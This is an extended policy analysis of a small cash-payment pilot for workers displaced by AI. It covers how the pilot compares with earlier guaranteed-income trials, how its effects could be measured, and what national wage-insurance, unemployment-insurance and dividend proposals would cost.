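On the evidence so far, critics are right that long-lasting payments of this size reduce work, but the effect is small. The reduction of 1.3 hours a week is about 16 minutes per working day. Critics are also right that, on average, study and care make up for only part of it.

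### What applies to laid-off office workers

The time recipients spent between jobs is the more relevant finding for most of the AI Dividend's first intake. The best-known finding, that fewer recipients had jobs, has little bearing on them because people who are already unemployed can't cut their hours. In the OpenResearch study, the time between jobs grew by 0.8 months, or about 10%. That is close to what the Austrian severance pay study implies for people who had just lost steady jobs, even though the two groups had little in common. The AI Dividend will probably lengthen some participants' job searches by a few weeks.

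About a fifth of OpenResearch's participants had a bachelor's degree, and the estimated effect on their wages was a small increase that could be due to chance. They were only a subgroup, and most were presumably in low-paid work rather than trying to return to a profession. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that $1,000 a month would lead educated workers to give up on work.

The pilot could lead participants' partners to work more or less. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, a study of the OpenResearch couples, found that recipients' partners were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. When a programmer loses their job, their partner may take on extra shifts to pay the mortgage. The pilot's payments might let the partner drop those shifts, but they are too small for most partners to stop working.

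The relief from worry about rent should carry over reasonably well to workers displaced by AI, since tenants fear eviction whatever job they used to have. This relief appeared in Compton and in Long Beach's 2023 group, but not clearly in its 2024 group. Participants with large savings would benefit less.

Improvements in mood may take a different form in this pilot. OpenResearch's recipients became $1,000 a month richer, but a programmer who has lost a $100,000 salary is far poorer than before, even with the AI Dividend. She may become less happy during the year, and the money may only make the decline smaller.

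OpenResearch's finding on job quality is also hard to apply to workers displaced by AI. Its participants mostly chose among low-paid jobs, which may not differ much. Professional jobs vary far more in pay, so waiting for the right one could be worth more. But the studies of severance pay and unemployment benefits found little gain from a longer search. The OpenResearch trial also took place when employers were short of staff and the lowest wages were rising quickly. A junior programmer in 2026 faces few openings, so more time to search may not help.

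No trial described here tests whether cash helps people leave a shrinking occupation. The Economic Security Project, which supports cash payments, argues in *Right on Time* (2026) that cash does the most good during life's transitions, and losing a career is one. But most of these trials enrolled people based on income or address, regardless of whether they were going through a transition. OpenResearch's recipients became more interested in starting businesses, but the study found no significant increase in the number who did.

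It is also unclear how long any benefits last. The UBI piloters network (2026) calls this question "largely unanswered" in its September newsletter.

### The trials compared with the AI Dividend

The Long Beach count in the table includes only the single parents in the study. The last column shows how each trial most resembles the AI Dividend.

| Trial | Who was paid | Monthly amount | Length | Recipients | Control group | Closest in |
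|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Dividend** | People who lost jobs, pay or openings to AI | Up to $1,000 | 6–12 months | Nearly 50 | None reported | |
| Compton | Low-income households | $300–$600 | 2 years | 695 | 1,402 | Organiser |
| Long Beach, 2023 | Single parents in poverty | $500 | 1 year | 174 | 79 | Organiser and length |
| Long Beach, 2024 | Single parents in poverty | $500 | 1 year | 162 | 257 | Organiser and length |
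| OpenResearch | Low-income adults aged 21–40 | $1,000 | 3 years | 1,000 | 2,000, paid $50 | Amount |
| Stockton | Adults in lower-income areas | $500 | 2 years | 125 | About 200 | Small size |
| Finland | Unemployed people on flat-rate benefits | €560, replacing benefits | 2 years | 2,000 | About 173,000 | Job status |
| Alameda | Low-income households | $1,000 | 2 years | 150 | Yes | Amount |
| Brookline | Residents of public or subsidised housing | $750 | 1 year | 53 | None reported | Size, length and added coaching |

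## Measuring whether the payments helped

Merchant, as quoted by Gadget Review, reported at the launch that the organisers of the AI Dividend hoped to "gather data about the impact the funds have on workers" as well as help them. With at most 50 recipients, the organisers will be able to describe in detail what happened to people, but they will find it much harder to tell how much of it the payments caused.

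### What the organisers have announced

Eli Berk-Rauch is the pilot's research lead. Gadget Review reports that the organisers will track recipients through 2027, but this looks like a misreading of the payment period.

As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published any results or named an outside evaluator. There is also no public sign of a control group or a registered plan, which would state before the results come in which outcomes the researchers will measure and how. The organisers may have an unpublished plan, but if they release it only with the results, readers won't be able to tell whether the researchers picked the outcomes that looked best.

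What We Will and the advocacy group TechEquity are separately surveying tech workers about layoffs and AI in their jobs. People can answer anonymously and need no connection to the pilot, so the survey can't measure what the payments did. The two groups say the answers could support "pro-labor legislative campaigns".

Opponents of guaranteed income will look for signs that the organisers wanted a particular answer. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative think tank, wants states to ban such programmes, and its *Guaranteed Failure* claims that pilots exist to produce research favouring a national basic income.

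Hiring an outside evaluator would only partly answer this charge. The Jain Family Institute, which led the evaluation of the Compton Pledge, describes its aim as policy change, not research for its own sake. In Ann Arbor, one university centre designed, ran and evaluated the pilot, yet its researchers reported no significant improvement in food or housing security after a year, according to Shaw's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. Publishing the evaluation plan and the data would probably protect readers better than using a formally independent evaluator.

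### Why before-and-after figures mislead

A before-and-after count of participants in work would be the easiest figure to publish, but it wouldn't show whether the payments helped. Most participants join without a steady job, so the count would almost certainly rise anyway.

Suppose each jobless participant has a 10% chance of finding work in any month without help. After a year, 72% of them would have found a job. If the payments lowered that monthly chance to 9%, roughly as severance pay did in Austria, 68% would have found one. The organisers could truthfully announce that two thirds of these participants had found work, even though the payments had lowered the figure by four percentage points.

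People also tend to join a programme like this when things are at their worst. Grey describes the time after his last contract as one of the hardest periods of his life. Someone in that position will probably be better off a year later even without a stipend. Economists call the drop in earnings just before people enter a training programme "Ashenfelter's dip", after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it among American trainees in 1978.

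UpTogether, one of the organisations that ran the Brookline pilot, found in a survey that everyone who had been behind on rent had caught up. This result covers only people who were already behind, so it could show improvement but not whether other tenants fell behind during the year. Mureithi reports that the housing agency had also built the payments into a multi-year coaching programme, so the coaching may explain some of the improvement.

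Comparing the AI Dividend's recipients with the applicants it turned away would be a poor way to measure the payments' effect, because staff seem to favour people in urgent need. If recipients had a 5% chance of finding work each month and rejected applicants had a 10% chance, then 46% of recipients and 72% of rejected applicants would have found jobs after a year. The payments would appear to have done serious harm even if they had no effect. If staff had picked the most determined applicants instead, the payments would look better than they were.

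Rolling admission makes this worse, because someone who joined in March and someone the team rejected in September faced different job markets. If tech hiring picked up over the summer, everybody's chances would improve, and anyone relying on a before-and-after figure would mistake that improvement for an effect of the stipend.

Participants also get the services along with the cash. If Grey finds a job, neither he nor the organisers will know whether the stipend or the mentoring helped him find it.

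### How large an effect 50 people can reveal

A control group chosen by lottery would deal with most of these problems, since its members would join at the same low point and face the same job market. But in a small trial, luck alone can produce a large gap between two groups. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size is likely to tell apart from chance. For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, with two groups of equal size, it is approximately

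minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

- *p* is the share of the control group that finds work. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the outcome varies between people, and it is largest when *p* is one half.
- *n* is the number of people in each group. Because of the square root, researchers need four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.
- 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. If the payments did nothing, the study would still report an effect 5% of the time.
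- 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the minimum, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it.

With 50 people in each group and *p* equal to one half, the square root is 0.1. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect | Recipients in work, if half of the control group is | A year's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
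| 25 | 40 points | 90% or more, or 10% or less | $300,000 |
| 50 | 28 points | 78% or more, or 22% or less | $600,000 |
| 250 | 12.5 points | 62.5% or more, or 37.5% or less | $3 million |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 55% or more, or 45% or less | $18.8 million |

Real effects are usually much smaller than 28 points. Vivalt and colleagues found that $1,000 a month lowered employment by 4.1 points. The mentoring programme in Poland, which was unusually successful, raised the share of women with tech jobs by 13 points. A trial with 50 recipients would probably miss effects of either size, while one with 250 would have a good chance of detecting a 13-point effect.

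A small trial that finds a statistically significant effect will probably exaggerate its size. Suppose the AI Dividend raised employment by 10 percentage points. A trial with 50 people in each group would have about a 17% chance of detecting this, and only if chance widened the measured gap to roughly 20 points, twice the true effect. Choosing studies because their results were significant therefore risks overstating the effect. The Inclusive Economy Lab (2025) at the University of Chicago warns that early results on cash need careful interpretation, but its literature review highlights studies partly for their statistical significance, along with their size and rigour.

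A finding of no significant difference is just as easy to over-interpret. Ann Arbor's pilot paid 100 people and compared them with another 100, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. After a year, between 58% and 61% of each group had trouble affording food. That gap of at most three points had a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the payments may still have made a useful difference. Rebeccah Sokol, one of the researchers, suggested that people had spread the $528 a month over too many needs for any single measure to change. She may be right, but the small sample is enough to explain the result.

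Enlarging only the control group has a limited benefit. With 50 recipients, increasing the number of controls from 50 to 200 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 28 points to 22, and no number of controls would lower it below 20. The minimum detectable effect rises again when people stop answering surveys. If half of each group dropped out, as happened in Long Beach, a trial that began with 50 people in each group could detect effects no smaller than a trial with 25 in each.

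Small trials are slightly better at detecting changes in outcomes measured on a scale. With 50 people in each group, a study could detect a change as small as 0.56 standard deviations. The clearest benefit in Compton, greater housing security, was 0.29 standard deviations, which would take about 190 people in each group to detect. If the organisers reached their $3 million target and paid 250 people for a year, a good trial could test whether workers displaced by AI see the same benefit.

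### Designs the pilot could use

The organisers had nearly filled their 50 places by May, so they could use a lottery only for a later intake. The costs below are rough estimates that leave out the recipients' stipends and the cost of running surveys.

| Design | Extra cost | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery: 50 people paid, 50 not | $30,000 to pay the control group $50 a month for a year | Effect of cash and services together, if 28 points or more |
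| Random start dates: 25 people now, 25 in six months | Almost nothing | Effect over the first six months, if 40 points or more |
| Matched workers in wage records | $20,000–$50,000 for an analyst and access to data | Gap in employment and earnings, which other differences between the groups may explain |
| Services alone for 50 more people | About $300,000 with professional staff, far less with volunteers | What the cash adds to the services, if 28 points or more |
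| Close interviews with all 50 recipients | About $36,000 | How people used the money and time, but not how they would have done without it |

Ann Arbor's pilot cost $1.6 million over two years. Payments account for about $1.27 million of that, which leaves roughly $330,000 for running and evaluating the programme, more than the AI Dividend's entire initial fund.

In a lottery, staff would screen applicants as they do now and then draw names from those who qualify. Luck would then decide whether someone facing eviction gets help, so the organisers could fill a few emergency places by judgement and leave those people out of the comparison between applicants who were drawn and those who were not. If there are more eligible applicants than places, a lottery is at least as fair to everyone else as a decision by staff.

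A draw among so few people could easily put most of the senior engineers in one group. The organisers could prevent this by pairing similar applicants and drawing one from each pair. Paying the control group $50 a month, as OpenResearch did, would use money that could support two and a half more recipients for a year.

Some advocates, including UpTogether head Jesús Gerena in a commentary for Fortune, have argued against calls for more studies (Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*). That argument is stronger for cash to low-income families, which researchers have tested dozens of times, than for cash to displaced office workers. One lottery with 100 people would settle very little, but other researchers could combine its results with those of similar trials. Ten trials of that size that used the same questions could together detect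 an effect of about nine points.

With **random start dates**, everyone on a waiting list eventually gets paid, and a draw decides who goes first. During the first six months, the people still waiting serve as the control group. This suits a programme raising money as it goes. But once the second group starts, there is nobody left to compare the first group with, so the organisers couldn't learn whether benefits last. People who know money is coming may also borrow against it or put off taking a job. They would need a promise that they will be paid even if they find work while waiting.

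**Wage records.** With participants' consent, a researcher could use state earnings records to compare them with workers who had similar pay in the same industry and lost their jobs at about the same time. This is the only one of the five comparisons that could still include the people who joined in 2026. It would work best for laid-off engineers and worst for freelancers, whose income mostly doesn't appear in these records. The organisers might also have to negotiate with several states for data on a handful of people in each.

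Matching can't account for things the records don't contain, such as a looming eviction or a good portfolio. In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested how much this matters. He took a US employment programme that had assigned places at random, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and found that the usual statistical methods often gave badly wrong answers.

**Services alone.** To find out what the cash adds, the organisers could randomly assign one group of applicants to get mentoring and training without the stipend. The laid-off Oracle workers wouldn't be a suitable comparison group for this, because they probably received little training. People without a stipend will drop out of training more often, so researchers should compare everyone assigned to each group, not just those who finished.

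If Salazar is right that retraining works better when people also receive cash, training should raise employment more among those who get the stipend. Testing this requires four groups, which receive cash, services, both or neither. A pilot with 25 people in each group has no realistic chance of testing the idea, because it could detect a difference only if training raised employment by at least 56 percentage points more with cash than without it.

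**Interviews.** The organisers can interview all 50 participants. Six one-hour interviews with each would make 300 interviews, which would cost $36,000 at three hours of staff time per interview and $40 an hour. OpenResearch interviewed 155 people in depth once or twice a year alongside its surveys, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*.

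In Ann Arbor, participants told interviewers that they were relieved to have a small buffer when a client paid late, and that they had not felt shamed for needing help. The main measures had missed both. An interviewer could ask the AI Dividend's participants which job offers they turned down and why, or what they would have done about last month's rent without the stipend. Their answers would still be guesses, and they may be reluctant to criticise a programme that pays them, so someone other than their mentor should conduct the interviews.

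For the first 50 recipients, a small research budget is best spent on interviews and careful records, because a comparison of that size is unlikely to detect a realistic effect on employment. If the organisers raise enough to pay 250 people, they should choose the recipients by lottery.

### Which outcomes to record

Researchers who test many outcomes will usually find something. If the payments did nothing and the study tested six unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success would be about 26%. The organisers should therefore choose one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence. Since the pilot aims to get people into work, the time this takes is the natural choice. In rough order of usefulness, they could record:

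1. **Months to a job.** The organisers should publish the share of people still looking in each month, not the average time among those who found work. If five people out of ten find jobs after three months and the rest are still looking after 12, that average is three months, which ignores half of the group. Even this measure needs a large effect. In a trial with 100 people, 75 of whom found work, recipients would have to find jobs at nearly twice the control group's monthly rate for the difference to show reliably.
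2. **Pay compared with the old job.** The average should count people without work as earning nothing, because otherwise it improves when the lowest-paid stop working.
3. **Debt.** Card balances and overdue bills change within weeks, and participants can check them against statements. They also show whether someone got through the year only by borrowing.
4. **Housing.** Missed rent, forced moves and eviction filings matter a great deal to the people concerned. Only a few participants are likely to face eviction in a year, so one or two cases could swing the result.
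5. **Health.** A standard questionnaire on stress and depression is cheap, but early gains may fade, as they did in OpenResearch's trial.
6. **Dropout.** The organisers should record who leaves the training and who stops answering surveys. Dropout from training says little about whether participants' lives improved, but missing answers affect how far anyone can trust the other five measures.

They should ask all of these questions when a person joins, every month or two during the payments, and again at least six months after they end. The UBI piloters network describes a randomised study that followed up with participants 18 months after their programme ended. A similar follow-up of the AI Dividend's first recipients would take place in 2028.

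### Checking a claim of success

Anyone who reads that the AI Dividend worked, or that it failed, can ask the following questions:

- **Compared with whom?** A figure for recipients alone says nothing about the effect of the payments. A control group picked by lottery is the best comparison.
- **Out of how many?** If 20 of the 50 recipients answered a survey, "80% of respondents" means 16 people.
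- **How wide is the margin of error?** With 50 people in each group, a 10-point gap in employment has a margin of about 20 points either way.
- **Did the researchers choose this outcome in advance?** If not, it may be the best of many.
- **What counts as a job?** Ten hours a week of gig work and a salaried engineering post are very different results.
- **When did they measure it?** Relief from debt in the sixth month of payments may be gone six months after they stop.
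- **Was it the cash?** Unless another group got only the services, the result belongs to the whole package.
- **Who did the analysis, and can others check it?** Organisers who are raising money have a reason to prefer good news, so outsiders should be able to examine the data, with participants' names removed.

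## Turning a pilot into a public programme

The AI Dividend pays about 50 people. A government running a similar programme for the whole country would have to decide whether to pay people who lost work to AI, people who are poor or jobless for any reason, or everyone. That decision affects the cost far more than the size of the monthly payment does.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The costs in the table are the pilot's full rate, $12,000 a year, multiplied by the number of people paid. They exclude administration and services, and are based on a US labour force of about 170 million.

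| Who gets $1,000 a month | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in job cuts that employers blamed on AI, January to November 2026 | 142,393 | $1.7 billion |
| A million displaced workers | 1 million | $12 billion |
| Everyone unemployed, at a rate of 4.3% | 7.3 million | $88 billion |
| Everyone unemployed, at a rate of 10% | 17 million | $204 billion |
| Every adult | 260 million | $3.1 trillion |

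Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, gave Semafor an even higher figure for universal payments. He said $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. Paying a million displaced workers the same amount would take less than 0.2% of the budget.

The net cost of a universal payment would be lower than the trillions paid out, because the government would take much of the money back in tax. A couple who receive $24,000 and pay $24,000 more in tax are no better or worse off. But Congress would still have to pass those taxes, and voters would notice them.

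### Paying people who lost work to AI

Payments tied to AI are the cheapest option and the most similar to the pilot. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan (2026), proposes a way to insure workers against disruption caused by AI and estimates what it would cost.

In 2001 Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance, which pays people who lose a steady job and then take a lower-paid one. Their plan would have covered half of the drop in pay, up to $10,000 a year, until two years after the job loss. Someone who found work quickly would therefore have collected more than someone who took a year. They wanted to cover long-serving workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, which avoids having to prove the cause.

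The federal government ran a narrower version under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). It covered workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade and whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. It paid them half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. A customer service worker whose pay fell from $44,770 a year to $34,770 would get $5,000 a year, reaching the maximum after two years. An engineer whose pay fell from $100,000 to $45,000 would also get $10,000, but that would replace only 9% of the pay he lost over those two years.

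Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied this scheme in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by comparing people on either side of its age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, mostly because they spent less time without a job. The government got its money back through extra income tax and lower spending on unemployment insurance (UI).

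Anthropic (2026) recommends wage insurance but notes that results from other countries are weaker. In a Canadian trial in the 1990s, officials offered displaced workers 75% of their lost pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer did little to speed up their return to work. The American result also comes from people around 50, who may have few other ways to recover their old pay, so it is weaker evidence about a 25-year-old programmer.

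Wage insurance could be much cheaper than the AI Dividend's flat payment. If a million people each took a job paying $10,000 less than before, covering half the difference would cost $5 billion a year instead of $12 billion. But the pilot was also designed to include graduates who have never had a job, and so have no old wage to insure, and freelancers, many of whom would struggle to document theirs.

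TAA drew on general federal revenue. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues for a separate insurance scheme, partly because employers don't bear the full cost of layoffs under present rules. An employer's UI contribution rate rises after layoffs, but only up to a cap, so a company already at the cap can dismiss another thousand people without paying a higher rate.

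If relatively few people lose their jobs to AI and most find others within a year, wage insurance would suit the problem well. It rewards a quick return to work, and spending stops after the two years. It would fail in a long shortage of jobs, because it pays nothing to people who can't find one. Spending might even fall as conditions got worse. Payments for job losses caused by AI would still help if they continued during unemployment, but officials would have to judge the cause of millions of losses, and TAA's investigators fell behind with far fewer cases.

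### Paying people who are poor or out of work for any reason

Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Business Insider he was "1000% for scaling up unemployment insurance and anti-poverty policies" when asked about the AI Dividend, according to *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program*. He thought such help made sense for people who needed new skills or were nearing retirement. But he said governments already struggle to balance their budgets, and he couldn't see one making monthly payments to a large part of the population.

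Luck's criticism applies much more to universal basic income (UBI) than to the pilot, which pays a small group, many of them in need. He and the organisers disagree mainly about who should qualify. Under his approach, a programmer whose start-up ran out of money would get the same help as one whose employer replaced him with software. That seems fairer, since both have the same rent to pay, and the programme would not have to determine whether AI caused each job loss.

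The existing unemployment insurance system would need a lot of repair first. In Florida, it pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. That comes to $3,300, just over a quarter of what the AI Dividend pays in a year.

Many people eligible for unemployment insurance never apply. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from Equitable Growth, blames confusing rules and a complicated application. In a later paper, Equitable Growth argues for strengthening social insurance before any large disruption. It wants laid-off workers, new entrants to the workforce, people returning to it and the underemployed to be able to search properly for a job or retrain. It repeated its call for early action in November, in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*.

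A wider system like this would reach many of the pilot's recipients, but it would miss people who work full-time for less than they used to earn, such as a copywriter who now corrects machine drafts at half her old rate. Means-tested aid would help her only if her income fell low enough, and it would exclude an unemployed engineer whose partner earns a good salary.

Employers pay for regular unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, which is a poor match for AI because a company that replaces staff with software has fewer employees to pay the tax on. Paying a million people $400 a week for the usual 26 weeks would cost $10.4 billion, and a full year would cost twice that. The National Employment Law Project's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* estimates that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of economic activity. That return is most plausible in a recession,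 when shops and workers are idle. It would probably be lower if AI displaced office workers while the rest of the economy was booming.

UI can already expand when unemployment rises, through a federal programme called Extended Benefits, but the mechanism is badly suited to slow or lasting job losses. Under the basic rule, a state adds up to 13 weeks of benefits if two things are true:

1. At least 5% of the workers covered by UI are claiming regular benefits.
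2. That share is at least 20% higher than it was at the same time of year, on average, in the previous two years.

Graduates who never qualified and people whose benefits have run out don't count towards the 5%. The comparison with earlier years is also a problem, because if unemployment jumps and stays high, after two years the current rate is no longer 20% above the earlier ones and the extra weeks of benefits stop. States can adopt a more generous rule based on total unemployment, but it also compares the current rate with recent years. For this reason, Congress had to let states look back a further year after the 2008 financial crisis.

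Anthropic wants the extension to be automatic and the same in every state. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, also calls for automatic triggers, along with a national minimum standard for UI. Reforms like these would work well in a short recession. But in a lasting shortage of jobs, UI would turn into long-term income support, and it would be hard to justify paying former engineers several times as much as former call-centre workers year after year.

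*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes giving unions responsibility for improved jobless benefits and retraining, which would also bring unemployed workers into contact with unions. This is the public plan closest to the pilot's own set-up, in which a worker group helps to run the payments. Employers and Republicans would have an obvious reason to oppose giving unions this role.

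If a programme provides only cash, recipients may also have to spend most of it on health insurance. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any programme for the long-term unemployed, because Americans who keep their employer's plan after losing a job must pay the employer's share as well as their own. The average plan for one person cost $9,325 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF. At that price, an engineer who kept her cover would have little more than $200 left from each $1,000 monthly payment.

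### Paying everyone

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes paying everyone a small amount and displaced workers more. The larger part of her plan in *Resilient by Design*, AI Adjustment Insurance, would provide longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. She modelled it on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), whose wage insurance got people back to work faster and more than paid for itself, according to Empiricrafting, a newsletter that interviewed her.

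The universal part is a Digital Dividend, a small cash benefit financed by a tax on the digital sector. Marinescu doesn't expect it to replace anyone's wages at first. It would give the government a working payment system and a source of revenue, so that Congress could raise the amount if jobs became scarce throughout the economy. She also argues that the usual worry that generous benefits discourage work matters less when there is little work available.

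Even a small universal payment is expensive, since each $100 a month for 260 million adults costs $312 billion a year. A payment that small would replace little of a laid-off programmer's wages, so the plan also needs the insurance. To pay out the insurance, the programme would again have to decide whose job loss AI caused, but people who failed that test would still get the universal payment.

The insurance would be the more useful part of Marinescu's plan if job losses were few and brief, because most of the Digital Dividend would then go to people AI hadn't harmed. If losses were large and lasting, the dividend would be more useful. This makes the plan the most adaptable of those described here, but the government would have to run two programmes, one of which might prove unnecessary.

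#### Alex Bores's trigger

Bores's "AI dividend" would start universal payments automatically if AI displaced enough workers. He compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Axios reports that some of the money would also go to training, education and independent oversight of AI. His proposed tax on AI use would fall on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill customers.

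A trigger partly answers Bourne's objection that it is fruitless to debate a huge benefit for "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". The payments cost nothing until the trigger is met, though the bill could then arrive suddenly. The "modest" tax on AI use described in Bores's policy memo would be unlikely to raise close to $3.1 trillion, so the payments would have to be far smaller than the pilot's or rely heavily on the government's shares in AI companies.

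Much also depends on the choice of trigger. Bores promised "clear economic triggers", but neither Axios nor Semafor reported a number. The unemployment rate, the obvious choice, could easily miss the kind of harm the pilot was set up to address. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing. If each missing job meant one more unemployed person, the rate would rise only from 4.3% to about 5.2%. A government that waited for 8% or 10% would do nothing for the graduates who couldn't find a first job.

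#### Bernie Sanders's public fund

Sanders would start paying without waiting for job losses. His bill, summarised in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would work as follows:

1. Any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI would hand over half of its shares as a one-time tax. The definition includes data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics.
2. A company that also had other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, so that the public's stake was only in AI.
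3. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares. It could use its votes to block company decisions that it thought would harm the public.
4. Each year the fund would pay the Treasury 5% of its market value for cheques to the public and other spending, such as health care, education and housing.

Five percent of the public fund's estimated $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. The promised cheques of $1,000 would use almost all of that and leave very little for health care or housing. To pay everyone the pilot's $12,000 a year, the fund would have to grow to about $82 trillion.

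Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, points out another difficulty. OpenAI, Anthropic and other valuable AI companies don't make a profit. Shares in an unprofitable company usually pay no dividends, so the commission might have to sell some of its holdings every year to fund the cheques. If share prices rose by less than 5% a year, the public's stake would gradually shrink.

Sanders answered that Americans couldn't lose money because they would get the stock for nothing. They wouldn't lose money on the purchase, but people who had come to rely on the cheques would lose income if share prices fell. The $200 million threshold would also give the owners of a growing company a strong reason to stay just below it. The bill has rules against moving offshore, but stopping a founder from selling less would be harder.

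No resident would have to prove anything to qualify, so in principle the plan misses nobody. But it would pay displaced workers the same as everyone else, and the AI Dividend pays as much in a month as this plan would in a year, $1,000. The cheques would make almost no difference if job losses were small and brief. They could grow in a lasting shortage of jobs, since the AI companies would probably be worth more if their products replaced much of the workforce. But if competition kept AI cheap, the gains would go to the businesses that use it, and the public fund would have no stake in most of them.

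### Where the AI companies stand

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026. It ties each set of policies mainly to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans in time, wage insurance, training linked to employers, tax credits for companies that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer UI that starts automatically, aid for badly affected industries, monthly payments to people UI doesn't reach |
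| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves towards one flat rate, new taxes, and possibly UBI or public wealth funds |

The monthly payments in the second row are the closest match to the AI Dividend in any AI company's programme. They would go to displaced workers who had used up their UI and to new entrants who could show that they had looked for a job for some time. People who took work in fields short of staff, such as nursing or child care, would get more. Unlike participants in the pilot, new entrants would qualify whether or not AI was the reason they had no job.

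But Anthropic would hold these payments in reserve until unemployment reached about 10%, although it acknowledges that young workers in exposed occupations already face weaker job growth. It says governments should also watch other signals, including wages and underemployment. For now, it recommends investment accounts, which it says do nothing to cushion near-term job losses.

Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a brief shock could do harm if jobs became permanently scarce, because they would tie income more closely to employment. In that case, it expects to phase out some of its early measures, but it would extend wage insurance and make it more generous. At 10% unemployment, it would support regulation to slow displacement, provided the rules applied to every company. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of the cost of the worst case, but does not name a tax rate.

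Sanders's summary says Anthropic proposed a national fund with stakes in AI. But the June framework only lists such funds and UBI among ideas for research, and says the company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario.

OpenAI has gone further on public ownership. According to the same summary, it has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no investments. Munis reports that Sam Altman met Sanders for nearly an hour in June and agreed that the public should own shares in AI companies, but would not support a 50% stake.

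Altman's view of cash payments is less clear. He spent $14 million of his own money on the OpenResearch study but no longer thinks UBI is a good plan, according to Business Insider. But Semafor lists him as a supporter of something like Elon Musk's "universal high income", which would be regular federal cheques. The reports could both be accurate if Altman now wants everyone to own a share of the companies instead of receiving a fixed payment. The difference matters to someone behind on rent because a fixed payment doesn't fall with the stock market.

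A company can easily support sharing the gains from AI in principle while no law requires it to do so. Axios reports that political groups funded by AI billionaires have spent heavily to defeat Bores. He also co-wrote New York's AI safety law, so their spending may have little to do with his dividend proposal. Sanders told reporters that the industry's ability to finance campaigns made it very hard to negotiate with AI companies.

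### The opposition

Opponents on the right object to the cost and the principle. Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that earlier programmes did little for workers in transition and that new ones could "idle millions". The Labor Department's evaluation of TAA supports them, but Hyman's later study found large gains in earnings, and TAA's wage insurance got people back to work faster. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected in 2023 that people living on UBI would be like zoo animals kept by the government.

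Conservative opposition has already led some states to ban local guaranteed income programmes. The Foundation for Government Accountability has campaigned for such bans, and by the end of 2024 Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had adopted them. In June 2024 the Texas Supreme Court blocked Harris County, which includes Houston, from starting payments of $500 a month to nearly 2,000 low-income households. These restrictions apply to public bodies, so a charity could probably still pay people in those states, but it could not count on a city there to take over a successful pilot.

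Democrats are divided as well. Gene Sperling (2026), who was chief economic adviser in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, argues in *On AI* that full employment should be the goal. He objects that UBI and the newer AI dividends pay everyone the same amount regardless of need or job status, and that UBI's backers accept permanently higher joblessness. His argument is strong against the Sanders and Bores plans but weaker against the pilot, which selects people who lost work and tries to help them find more.

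Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would tax AI and spend the money on creating jobs. The government would raise the tax rate whenever AI was eliminating jobs faster than the revenue could replace them, much as it adjusts each quarter the fee on telephone companies that funds subsidised phone service. Casar accepts that the tax might slow the adoption of AI and sees that as partly an advantage. Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service programme.

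Public jobs would suit people who want to work but can't find an employer, and would avoid much of the argument about paying people who don't work. However, a government would need time to create a million useful jobs, whereas a cheque can arrive within weeks. Federal relief payments during the pandemic showed this was possible, and their success increased interest in guaranteed income, OPB reported.

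### What governments have done so far

No US government is known to have adopted any of these plans for workers displaced by AI. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026 with no cosponsors, and Munis judged it unlikely to become law. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends, he will have to introduce it again. The Hawley–Warner bill on reporting AI layoffs faces the same deadline. Bores's dividend was a campaign proposal, and the plans of Litan, Marinescu and Equitable Growth are papers without accompanying bills.

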